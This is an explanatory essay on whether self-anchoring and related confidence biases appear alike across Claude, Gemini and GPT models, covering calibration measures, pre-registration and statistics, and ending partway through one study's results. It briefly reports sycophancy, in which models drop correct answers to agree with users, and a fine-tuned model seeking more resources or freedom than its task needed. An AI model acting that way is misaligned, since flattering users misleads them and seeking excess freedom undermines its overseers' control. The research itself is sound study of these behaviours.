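# Whether cognitive biases such as self-anchoring appear alike in different families of language model

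## Anchoring, confidence and what it means for a bias to generalise

A cognitive bias is a systematic error of judgment. People who share one tend to err in the same direction, so their errors don't cancel out as random ones would. Large language models learn from text that people wrote, and they often respond much as people do when researchers give them the same psychological tests. One such effect is self-anchoring, in which an answer a model has already given changes how confident it later reports being. This matters to anyone who relies on a model's estimate of its chance of being right, because that estimate may depend on when in the conversation the model is asked for it. Researchers have not settled whether such effects occur in language models generally or only in some developers' models. If they are general, a correction that works on one model has a good chance of working on the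 next; otherwise, each new model needs to be tested separately.

### An outside number, the model's own answer, the user's opinion

Anchoring is the tendency of a judgment to move towards an earlier number or answer that should not affect it. In the best-known demonstration, which Tversky and Kahneman (1974) reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, the experimenters spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to get a number between 0 and 100. The subjects first judged whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. Although the number was plainly irrelevant, the median estimate was 25 in the group that started from 10 and 45 in the group that started from 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number in front of them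 and adjust it too little.

People can also anchor on a number they produced themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and the other saw the same numbers in rising order. The right answer is 40,320, but the median estimate was 2,250 for the falling sequence and 512 for the rising one. Presumably the students multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated from that result, which served as their anchor.

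This is the closest human parallel to self-anchoring in a language model, where the anchor is the model's own earlier answer. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (Harshavardhan, 2026) borrows the term from Tversky and Kahneman and defines the effect so that confidence may rise or fall. The term fits a little loosely, because an estimate of 25 is visibly close to an anchor of 10, whereas a level of confidence has no such number to move towards. A model that sees its earlier answer might become more or less confident in it, and the direction can only be found by experiment.

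Sycophancy means giving way to what the user appears to believe or want. It is distinct from anchoring, but closer to it than it looks. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly, added a sentence in favour of a wrong option, and varied only the source of that sentence. They tested Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6, Luna and Terra. The models gave up a right answer more often for the user's unsupported belief than for a neutral third party's, and far more often still for an apparently credible outside source. Telling a model that only an independent grader, not the user, would see its reply made little difference. Shapira and colleagues conclude that factual sycophancy is largely a matter of giving a claim in the conversation more weight than its evidence deserves.

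Sycophancy and self-anchoring may both be cases of earlier text influencing a later reply, but an experiment still has to distinguish them. The follow-up "Are you sure?" draws attention to the model's own answer and also hints that the user doubts it, so either could cause a later change in confidence.

### What a model's "earlier answer" is

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes each token from the conversation so far, and the computation does not change the model. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* and OpenAI's *Conversation state* both describe the companies' basic services as stateless, meaning that a programmer continues a conversation by sending the earlier messages again with the new one. Both companies can also store the history on their own servers, but the model still receives the earlier text as input, and OpenAI charges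 for it each time.

A model's earlier answer is a passage in a transcript, labelled as the model's. Psychologists can't make a person forget having answered a question, but experimenters working with a model can start a new conversation in which it has no memory of having answered. They can also blank out the answer and leave the rest of the transcript unchanged. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) does this by replacing the model's first choice with "xx". With Claude, experimenters can also make up an earlier answer, because Anthropic lets programmers write turns in Claude's name that Claude never produced.

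Models normally pick each token partly at random, so if an experimenter asks one question in five fresh conversations, the five confidence figures will vary a little even without an anchor. Drift within a single conversation is evidence of self-anchoring only if it exceeds that variation.

### Model families

A model family is a set of models from one developer that share a pretrained base or a training recipe. Examples are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model can continue a document but does not yet behave like an assistant. In post-training, the developer turns it into an assistant by training it further on examples of instructions and good responses (instruction tuning), and usually also on people's judgments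 of which of two replies is better. Different developers' pretraining text probably overlaps a good deal, but their post-training methods are largely their own, so there is some reason to expect both similarities and differences between families.

Models in the same family can also differ a great deal. Shapira and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 adopted an answer suggested by the user 21% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. Opus 5 was also much less likely to follow a credible source when that source was right. If a test uses only one model from each developer, a gap between those models may therefore not reflect a difference between families.

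### Measuring confidence

Stated confidence is a model's answer, in words or numbers, when asked how likely it is to be right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) required each model to give a whole number from 0 to 100 with its multiple-choice answer, where 25 meant a pure guess among four options.

Token confidence is the probability that the model assigns to its answer as it writes it. Before the model produces "A" or "B", it computes an output score, or logit, for each possible token. A formula known as the softmax turns the logits *x* of the answer options into probabilities:

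$$c_i=\frac{e^{x_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{x_j/\tau}}$$

If a model assigns a logit of 2 to A and 0 to B, its token confidence in A is 0.88 at a temperature τ of 1. Raising τ flattens the probabilities, and researchers sometimes tune it so that confidence matches accuracy as closely as possible. Kumaran and colleagues chose a τ of 3.3 for Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. At that temperature, the same logits give a confidence of 0.65 in A.

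Comparisons across families must mostly rely on stated confidence, because developers of commercial models often withhold the logits. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) also ran into a problem with token confidence in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. When a model reasons in writing before it answers, a line such as "therefore the answer should be C" distorts the probability of the final "C", which makes it a poor measure of the model's confidence. The two kinds of confidence are not interchangeable either. Pawitan and Holmes (2025) found in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* that token probability only partly explained the confidence that GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral Large 2 stated.

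Calibration is agreement between confidence and the share of answers that are right. Of the answers that a well-calibrated model gives at 80% confidence, about 80% are correct. The usual measure of failure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The analyst sorts *N* answers into *M* groups, or bins, of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers *n* in it:

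$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_m-\mathrm{conf}_m\bigr|$$

Suppose a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence and gets seven right. All ten fall in one bin with a gap of |0.70 − 0.90|, so the ECE is 0.20. Now add ten answers at 60% confidence, of which eight are right. The second bin's gap is also 0.20, this time because the model was underconfident. The ECE over all twenty answers is therefore still 0.20, even though average confidence and accuracy are both 75%. Because ECE ignores the sign of the error, both Michael and colleagues and ffrench-Constant and colleagues also report average confidence minus accuracy, which is positive for an overconfident model and negative for an underconfident one.

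ECE also depends on the choice of bins. If the analyst had put all twenty answers into one bin, the two errors would have cancelled and the ECE would have been zero. ffrench-Constant and colleagues use ten equal bins, while Michael and colleagues add an eleventh for answers at exactly 100%, so ECE figures from different papers are only roughly comparable. Small samples can also inflate ECE. A perfectly calibrated model that gives ten answers at 90% confidence gets exactly nine right only about 39% of the time, and otherwise its ECE is above zero by chance.

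### Models are usually too sure

Language models tend to be overconfident. In a pre-registered study, Michael and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. Older models did worse. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) found that five GPT and Llama models overestimated their accuracy by between 20% (o1) and 60% (GPT-3.5). People who answered questions from the same set expected to be right 70% of the time and were right 66% of the time.

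Part of models' overconfidence seems to come from post-training and part from the act of answering. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) report in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* that instruction tuning harms calibration. They also report that models are more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own than when it is presented as the user's, an effect they call ownership bias.

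An experiment on older models supports the same conclusion. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) gave models ten questions at a time. In one version, the model answered them and estimated how many it had got right. In the other, it responded to one prompt with only an estimate of how many it could get right, and to a separate prompt with its answers. On expert-level physics questions, separating the two tasks cut the ECE from 0.65 to 0.17 for Claude 3 Sonnet, from 0.46 to 0.17 for Llama-3-70B and from 0.32 to 0.21 for GPT-4o. Lower confidence improves calibration only where confidence was too high, and on high-school biology, where all three models were right about nine times in ten, the separation made calibration slightly worse.

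Difficulty similarly affects overconfidence. Michael and colleagues asked models to guess a person's age at death, given the person's sex and an age already reached, and to state the probability that the guess was within a set number of years of the correct age. For a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. For a margin of 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5%, while the true probability was 92.0%. Psychologists have found the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect, in which confidence changes with difficulty, but not enough.

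The gap between confidence and accuracy varies widely in models released in 2026, even for a single model. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering, GPT-5.6 Sol put nearly all its answers in the top confidence band, at about 98% on average, and was right about 82% of the time. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a small test of matching three answers to the ages of their authors, the same model was almost perfectly calibrated, with 64% confidence and 63% accuracy. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) gave 100 open conjectures in geometry to ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra. It estimated its chance of resolving one at 61.7% on average, and the observed rate was 10.3%. Comparisons between families need to use the same questions, since changing the task can evidently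 move the gap by about 50 percentage points.

On the same questions, recent Claude models tend to be less overconfident than their rivals. On the age-matching test, Claude Fable 5 stated 67% confidence and was right 94% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 87% and was right 76% of the time. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) gives a median expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.066 for Claude Opus 5, 0.073 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.075 for Claude Sonnet 5. The other 16 language models in the comparison were all above 0.157. Family is still only a rough guide to calibration, since in ffrench-Constant and colleagues' benchmark Gemini 3.1 Pro had an ECE of 0.086 and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had 0.344. None of these tests covers the newest models of December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4.

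### Four senses of "generalise"

Asking whether a bias generalises across families involves at least four questions. Is the effect present in each family? Does it run in the same direction? Is it of similar size? Does it take the same form, appearing on the same kinds of question and in the same measure? The answer can be yes to some of these and no to others, as an invented example shows. An experimenter puts twenty questions, half factual and half open-ended, to two models, P and Q, from different developers. Each model states its confidence once in a fresh conversation and once with its own earlier answer in view.

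| Average stated confidence | Factual, fresh | Factual, own answer in view | Open-ended, fresh | Open-ended, own answer in view | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 80% | 86% | 80% | 86% | +6 points |
| Model Q | 95% | 95% | 70% | 58% | −6 points |

If six points is more than the variation between fresh conversations, both models show self-anchoring, with the same overall size but in opposite directions. P's confidence rises on all questions, while Q's falls by 12 points on open-ended questions and does not change on factual ones. A researcher who checked only whether the effect was present would conclude that it generalises. One who averaged the two models would get a change of zero and might conclude that there is no effect.

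The form can also differ in ways this table would miss. A model's stated confidence might change while its token confidence does not, or its accuracy might change while its confidence stays the same, which would show up only in the ECE.

Direction is probably the most important of the four for anyone who wants to correct the bias. Subtracting six points from every confidence figure that a model gives with its earlier answer in view would return P's average to its starting level but double Q's drop.

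## How a pre-registered test across models is designed

Self-anchoring may raise or lower a model's confidence, so a researcher who sees the results first can find a reason for almost any pattern. Pre-registration guards against this by having the researcher deposit the hypotheses, design and planned analysis in a public registry, which records the date, before collecting any data. Readers can then see which results the researcher predicted.

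Medical researchers were registering clinical trials long before psychologists began pre-registering experiments. Psychologists had a strong reason to start. In 2015, a large project repeated published psychology experiments and got statistically significant results in 36% of them, compared with 97% of the originals. (By convention, a result is significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time.) Vaccaro (2026) cites these figures in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* and argues that experiments on language models need pre-registration even more.

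### Cheap reruns and many choices

A researcher testing a model chooses the developer, the version, the prompt wording, the temperature, the token limit, a rule for retrying failed calls, and a parser to extract the answer from the model's text. Vaccaro lists about thirty such choices. Most have several reasonable settings and no obvious default, so the number of possible experiments grows very fast with each added choice.

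Experiments on a model's behaviour cost little to rerun and are easy to vary. A researcher can try Claude, Gemini and GPT-4 and publish only the GPT-4 result, and readers won't know. Psychologists have similar freedom, but they must recruit and pay people for each new version of a study. Standard AI benchmarks also cost little to rerun, but their questions and scoring stay the same.

Vaccaro used anchoring to show how much this matters. The demonstration combined nine Gemini, OpenAI and Llama models with three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, making 2,430 versions of the experiment. Each version gave an anchoring index, where zero means no effect and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ran from below zero, meaning that estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. From this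 collection, someone could pick three models from different families and report either consistent, human-like anchoring or none at all. Each version used a single question, and averaging over many questions would remove some of the spread, so the demonstration probably overstates the danger for a large study, though not for one with only a handful of questions.

Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, see little benefit in pre-registering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Others say that researchers should publish their code instead, so that anyone can check the result. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes it easy to search for a version that works, and that published code reproduces the final version without revealing the ones the researcher dropped. This reply is convincing for claims about model families, since the researcher may have dropped a whole model.

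### The plan, from hypotheses to exclusions

A hypothesis should predict the direction of an effect. If a researcher predicts only that confidence will change when a model sees its earlier answer, then P's rise and Q's fall in the invented example both confirm the prediction. If the researcher predicts that confidence on factual questions will rise, Q's result could refute it. A claim that the effect generalises needs further hypotheses, such as that confidence rises in every model in the study and that no two models differ by more than five points.

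The researcher then records the dates of testing and each model's full version identifier, such as gpt-4-0125-preview instead of GPT-4, because developers sometimes change a model without changing its name. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Anyone who tests one family in March and another in May could mistake an update for a difference between families. For claims across models, Vaccaro adds that researchers should list every model beforehand and report every result. An effect found in all three models tested is much better evidence than one found in three of six when the other three go unreported.

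A model's settings are part of what is being tested, and the reasoning setting can matter a lot. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 6,000 medical answers, three-quarters of them subtly harmful. He then asked it questions that tempted it to seek more resources or freedom than its task required. It declined about as often as a version trained only on sound advice when reasoning was on, but 30 percentage points less often when reasoning was off. Researchers should also check what the model actually did, because some providers have not applied the limits experimenters set on reasoning.

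Researchers include the exact wording of their prompts in the plan because small changes in wording can alter the results. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2025) cites a test of reasoning about false beliefs on which GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.5% to zero when the story put an object on a box instead of in it. Finding a workable prompt usually takes trial and error. Vaccaro accepts this but wants researchers to disclose how many wordings they tried and on which models. Disclosure is especially important when comparing families, since a prompt tuned on Claude may produce an effect in Claude but not in GPT. Lin suggests registering twice, once before developing the questions and again before the main experiment.

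The basic control for self-anchoring is a fresh conversation. Blanking out the model's answer, as Kumaran and colleagues did, is stricter, because it keeps the conversation the same length. It also helps to ask a model every question twice. Kaplan did this with 40 configurations of two small models. Nothing changed between the two rounds, yet on one set of 30 questions the share of well-behaved answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points.

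The outcome measure should be a formula that leaves nothing to decide later. Harshavardhan's three-model study of self-anchoring uses the Confidence Drift Score, which is a model's stated confidence at the fifth turn of a conversation minus its stated confidence at the first. The measure also needs to be able to change in either direction. When a model already states 98% confidence, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on average in one audit, its confidence can hardly rise.

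In an early pre-registered study of a language model, *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) repeated 14 psychology studies on OpenAI's text-davinci-003, with about 1,000 runs of each. They could not carry out the planned analysis in six of the studies, because nearly every run gave the same answer to a key question. When they asked about politics, for example, 99.6% of runs chose "strongly conservative". With the options in reverse order, 99.3% chose "strongly liberal". Of the other eight studies, the model reproduced the original finding in three, while a large replication project with human participants had reproduced it in four. The model is long out of date, but the study remains a good example of what registration does even when analyses fail. It obliged Park and colleagues to report the six analyses they couldn't carry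 out and to label the reversed-order tests as exploratory.

The last part of the design is the rules for exclusions, since models sometimes refuse a question or ignore the required format. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) repeat a call once if the parser can't match the answer to an allowed label, and drop the item if that fails. They drop a model if more than half of its answers are invalid, which excluded Gemini 3 Pro Preview from their study. If two models refuse different questions, the researcher should compare them only on questions that both answered.

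### Items are the evidence, not calls

Before analysing anything, the researcher has to decide what counts as one observation. Model calls are cheap, so it is easy to collect 100 answers to each of ten questions, but these are not 1,000 independent observations. Answers to the same question resemble one another, and the hundredth adds almost nothing to the first fifty.

Suppose a test makes 1,000 calls across ten questions, and the model's confidence rises by 4 points on average. The true rise varies between questions with a standard deviation of 10 points, and repeated calls on one question vary with a standard deviation of 5. If the analysis treats the calls as 1,000 independent observations, the average rise is 11 standard errors from zero, which looks like overwhelming evidence. (The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an average.) If the analysis correctly treats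 the sample as ten questions, the average rise is only 1.3 standard errors from zero, which is very weak evidence.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the general formula. With *n* independent items and *K* calls per item,

$$\mathrm{SE}^2=\frac{\omega^2+\sigma^2/K}{n}$$

where ω² is the variance of the true effect between items and σ² is the variance between calls on the same item. Extra calls shrink only the second term. In one of Miller's examples, which compares two models on 198 questions, going from one call per question to ten lowers the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. By the same formula, an unlimited number of calls would lower it only to 6.6.

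Different questions can also overlap. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. Kaplan writes six paraphrases of each question but counts them as one item. If another AI model scores the answers, the choice of that model and its prompt adds error. Messing (2026) examined two applications in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* and found that standard errors that ignored this error were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

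Repeated calls can also distort the size of an effect. Psychologists often report *d*, the average difference divided by the standard deviation. In one study that Park and colleagues repeated with a model, people tended to see an expensive scarf as a more generous gift than a cheap coat, with a *d* of 0.78. The model's *d* was 9.25, because runs of one model vary far less than people do, which made the standard deviation tiny. Two model families could likewise have very different values of *d* even if their confidence moved by the same number of percentage points, so it is safer to compare effect sizes in percentage points.

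Three models count as only three observations, however many questions each one answers. Lin advises treating results from fewer than five models as descriptive of those models only. Lin suggests using at least 20 for a statistical analysis that treats the models as a sample from a wider population.

### Testing the difference itself

Finding a significant effect in one model but not in another doesn't show that the two differ, as the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern pointed out. Papers that compare models often make this mistake. Suppose confidence rises by 6 points in model A and by 3 points in model B, each with a standard error of 2.5. A's rise is significant (*p* = 0.016) and B's is not (*p* = 0.23). The difference between them is 3 points with a standard error of 3.5, which is far from significant (*p* = 0.40).

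The researcher should therefore test the difference directly. When both models answered the same questions, Miller recommends subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question and analysing those differences. This usually gives a smaller standard error, because the same questions tend to be hard for different models.

A test can also be more sensitive in one model than in another. With the same 30 questions, Kaplan could reliably detect a change of about 3 points in Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning on, but in Llama 3.1 8B, whose answers varied more, the change had to be 8 to 11 points. If both models had changed by 5 points, the test would probably have detected it only in Qwen.

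A non-significant result also doesn't show that an effect is absent. Showing that requires an equivalence test, in which the researcher decides in advance what size of shift would be too small to matter, say 5 points either way, and claims absence only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies within those limits. The interval is 90% because the method tests each limit separately at the 5% level. Model B's interval runs from −1.1 to 7.1, so the experiment doesn't establish whether B self-anchors. To show that two models have effects of about the same size, the researcher applies the same test to the difference between the effects.

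Testing several models on several outcomes raises the chance of a false positive. Three models and three outcomes require nine tests, and if no effect is real and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 37%. Comparing each pair of models on each outcome adds nine more tests and raises the chance to about 60%. Holm's procedure keeps it at or below 5%. The researcher ranks the *p*-values, compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first *p*-value above its threshold. If three tests give values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.04, only the first is significant, because 0.03 is above 0.025 (0.05 divided by two).

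The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient than Holm's correction and limits the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies either correction to every pair of models, including pairs a researcher might prefer not to report. Lin recommends keeping the set of main tests very small and using Holm's correction for it, and using Benjamini–Hochberg for a planned set of exploratory tests.

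### How many items are enough

Power is the probability that a test will detect an effect that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For a shift within one model, the number of items this takes is roughly

$$n\approx\left(\frac{2.8}{d}\right)^2$$

where *d* is the average shift divided by its standard deviation across items. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which comes from the 5% significance level, and 0.84, which comes from the 80% power. A medium effect, with a *d* of 0.5, gives 5.6 squared, or a little over 30 items.

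Comparing two models takes twice as many items as testing one if their shifts vary equally and independently across items, because the variance of the difference is then twice as large. An equivalence test needs slightly more items than the basic test, even if the true effect is exactly zero.

| Size (*d*) | Items to detect a shift of this size in one model | Items to detect a difference of this size between two models | Items to show that a shift is smaller than this |
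|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13 | 25 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 63 | 35 |
| 0.2 | 196 | 392 | 215 |
| 0.1 | 784 | 1,568 | 857 |

Real differences between models are often smaller than the effect itself. If *d* is 0.5 in one model and 0.25 in the other, detecting that difference takes about 250 items, eight times as many as detecting the larger effect. Running multiple tests also requires more items. If the researcher divides the 5% significance level equally among nine tests, detecting a medium effect in one model takes 53 items instead of 32.

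An informal calibration benchmark that one person posted on an internet forum shows how quickly these numbers grow. Six Claude and GPT models estimated the sizes of groups of birds and gave a range with each estimate. The author calculated in the pre-registration that separating Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Claude Opus 4.8 would take about 1,000 questions, but the benchmark had only 54 per model. By the formula above, 54 questions are enough to detect a *d* of about 0.4, and 1,000 are enough to detect a *d* of about 0.09. After seeing the results, the author estimated that separating Claude Sonnet 5 from Opus would take more than 3,000 questions, and acknowledged that part of what the benchmark had found was noise.

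### Deciding in advance what counts as failure

A plan should state which results would refute each hypothesis and which would leave it open. One model in which confidence clearly falls would refute the claim that confidence rises in every model. A model whose estimated change in confidence has a wide interval around zero would leave the claim open.

*The Self-Report Inversion* (2026), an informal study on its author's personal website, had such a rule. The prediction, frozen on 13 May 2026, was that a model would name an anchor as a source of bias more often if asked before giving its estimate than if asked afterwards. Each of 30 problems contained a misleading number, such as a population of 54 million for Senegal, which has about 18 million people. The prediction would hold if the difference was significant and its median was at least 15 percentage points. It would fail if the median was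 zero or negative, and anything in between would be inconclusive. As a control, some prompts replaced the anchor with an irrelevant line about a survey item.

The study made 1,620 calls to Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The main test included only combinations of problem and model in which the anchor had moved the estimate by at least 15%, and 8 of the 60 qualified. In those eight, the models named the anchor every time, whether the question came before or after the estimate. Across all 60, they named it 100% and 99.4% of the time, respectively.

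The prediction had failed by its own rule, but the prompt's wording made that result almost inevitable. The question was what *could* bias the estimate, and a misleading number could, even if it hadn't. The author registered a second experiment with a question about what had *actually* changed the estimate, and the rates fell to 8.9% before the answer and 5.0% after it. A short pilot would have revealed the ceiling. Vaccaro's template allows for this through rules set in advance, such as switching to harder questions if accuracy in the pilot exceeds 90%.

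### When the model already exists

Registration works best when the data don't exist yet. This is harder to ensure with language models than with human participants, because a researcher doesn't have to recruit anyone and can run the whole experiment in private, keep the version that worked and register it the next day. In Vaccaro's template, researchers attest that data collection hasn't begun and describe their pilots, though Vaccaro concedes that dishonest researchers can lie about both.

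As a stronger safeguard, Thomas and colleagues propose registering an experiment and then running it on the next suitable model to be released. They tried 11 configurations of prompts and settings on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, using two tasks with no real effect to find. The first was to judge how many peer reviews from 2020 were AI-written, and the right answer was presumably none. The second was to judge on which of two days a person had eaten fewer calories, and the later day was the right answer about half the time. When a configuration produced a false effect in one model, it failed to do so in the next model 73.9% of the time on the first task and 72.7% on the second. In the part of the study they had pre-registered, six of seven false effects disappeared with the next release, Grok 4.20.

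The second of those percentages is less impressive than it looks. Thomas and colleagues counted a false effect whenever a model chose the later day at least 53% of the time, usually over 100 cases. A model guessing at random would reach 53 out of 100 about 31% of the time, so about 69% of such effects would disappear on the next try by chance. Blocking chance results is still useful, since they cause much of the harm, but the figure is little help in judging whether a genuine quirk of one model carries over to the next.

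The median wait for a new model was about ten days. A test across families would take longer, because it needs a new model from each developer. Thomas and colleagues registered their study on 25 March 2026, and according to their list of releases, the last of the four developers to release an eligible model did so on 19 May.

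## A pre-registered test of self-anchoring in Claude, Gemini and GPT

The most direct test of self-anchoring across model families came out in early 2026. Harshavardhan, an independent researcher, compared Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, all of which now have successors. Harshavardhan describes the hypotheses as pre-registered, although the paper contains no link to a registration. The main hypothesis predicted that models would grow more confident as they built on their own answers. Only Claude's confidence changed significantly, and it fell.

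### What counts as drift

The study measures drift with the Confidence Drift Score:

$$\mathrm{CDS}=\mathrm{conf}(r_5\mid C_4)-\mathrm{conf}(r_1\mid C_0)$$

Here *r₅* is the model's reply at the fifth turn and *C₄* is the conversation up to that point. *C₀* is empty because nothing comes before the first turn. A model that states 87% confidence at the first turn and 78% at the fifth has a CDS of −0.09.

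Harshavardhan counts a systematic change in confidence as self-anchoring only if three conditions hold. The follow-up questions must be neutral, to rule out sycophancy. Most of the new text in the conversation must be the model's own. Accuracy must not change along with confidence, because a model that notices a mistake while explaining its answer ought to become less sure of it.

The paper proposes three mechanisms, which could pull in different directions:

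- **Repetition.** A model may treat a claim as better supported because the claim keeps appearing in the conversation, even though the model itself is the one repeating it. This would raise confidence.
- **The model's own text fills the context.** After a few long answers, most of what the model reads is its own writing, and the tone of that writing may carry over. Confident answers would then lead to more confident ones.
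- **Learned modesty.** People who are asked to explain themselves again and again often start to hedge. A model trained on human conversation may have picked up the habit, which would lower its confidence.

The five hypotheses were more specific:

1. Confidence rises over the turns when a model elaborates on its own answer.
2. Accuracy does not rise with it.
3. The expected calibration error (ECE) grows over the turns when a model elaborates, but not otherwise.
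4. The effect appears in all three models, though its size may differ.
5. The effect is larger on open-ended questions than on factual ones.

### Three ways of asking

Harshavardhan wrote 150 questions, 50 in each of three domains. The factual questions asked for specific, checkable claims. The technical questions required reasoning in mathematics, programming or logic. The open-ended questions asked for interpretation or evaluation and had no single correct answer. Two raters checked that people could answer the questions without looking anything up.

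The models then received questions in three conditions. In the single-question condition, the model answered once in a fresh conversation. In the elaboration condition, it answered and then responded to four follow-ups, with the full conversation in view each time. In the fresh-repeats condition, it answered the same question in five separate conversations, to measure the ordinary variation that drift has to exceed.

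To save money, Harshavardhan used only 15 questions per model in the elaboration condition, five from each domain. All three models ran at a temperature of 0.7 without a system prompt.

The follow-ups came from a set of five. Most were plain requests for more, such as "Can you elaborate on that in more detail?" One was "What are you most and least confident about in your answer?", which appeared once per question at a random position. According to the paper, this prompt also produced the models' probability estimates, though the paper doesn't explain how a prompt used once could supply a figure at both the first turn and the fifth. It is also less neutral than the others, since it invites the model to look for weak points in its own answer.

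Unlike fresh repeats, the elaboration condition includes the model's earlier answer, the user's requests for reasons and additions, and a longer conversation. A difference in confidence between the two conditions therefore shows that something about continuing the conversation changes confidence, but not that the earlier answer is the cause.

### Confidence fell in Claude and barely moved elsewhere

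The table shows the average CDS for each model, with the elaboration result also broken down by domain.

| Model | Elaboration, all questions | Fresh repeats | Elaboration, factual | Elaboration, technical | Elaboration, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.032 | −0.004 | 0.000 | −0.002 | −0.094 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.001 | +0.002 | 0.000 | 0.000 | +0.004 |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.007 | −0.006 | 0.000 | −0.004 | +0.026 |

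Claude's confidence dropped by 3.2 percentage points on average (*p* = .029). GPT-5.2's rose by 0.7 points (*p* = .181) and Gemini's by 0.1 (*p* = .164), but neither rise was significant. The first hypothesis therefore failed in all three models, and Claude's confidence changed in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

By the standardised measure *d*, GPT-5.2's shift (0.36) and Gemini's (0.38) were about equal, but only because Gemini's confidence varied so little between questions.

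For the second hypothesis, Harshavardhan compared the drift under elaboration with the drift across fresh repeats. The two differed significantly for Claude (*p* = .036) but not for GPT-5.2 (*p* = .230) or Gemini (*p* = .239). This is evidence that Claude's drop was more than ordinary variation between answers. But the hypothesis was about accuracy, which this comparison doesn't test.

The fourth hypothesis, that the effect would appear in all three models, also failed. The fifth had the most support, but that support is descriptive because the study did not test the difference between domains statistically. Drift was zero on factual questions in every model and largest on open-ended ones, where Claude's confidence fell from about 87% to about 78%. Each domain had five questions, so Claude's overall result comes almost entirely from its answers to five open-ended questions.

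Harshavardhan offers two explanations for the lack of drift on factual questions. The models stated 98% to 100% confidence in their factual and technical answers from the start, so their confidence could hardly rise. They may also be able to check a factual answer against what they know each time, which would keep their confidence steady. High initial confidence can't explain why confidence didn't fall, so if the findings of zero drift are correct, the second explanation is probably at least partly right.

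### Calibration error by turn

The third hypothesis was about ECE. In the fresh-repeat rows below, each "turn" is a separate conversation. The single-question condition gave the same figures as the first turn of elaboration.

| Model and condition | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, elaboration | 0.352 | 0.115 | 0.344 | 0.076 | 0.320 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, fresh repeats | 0.292 | 0.055 | 0.059 | 0.095 | 0.112 |
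| Gemini 3.1 Pro, elaboration | 0.331 | 0.199 | 0.332 | 0.066 | 0.333 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, fresh repeats | 0.327 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| GPT-5.2, elaboration | 0.355 | 0.196 | 0.484 | 0.059 | 0.629 |
| GPT-5.2, fresh repeats | 0.354 | 0.123 | 0.077 | 0.084 | 0.144 |

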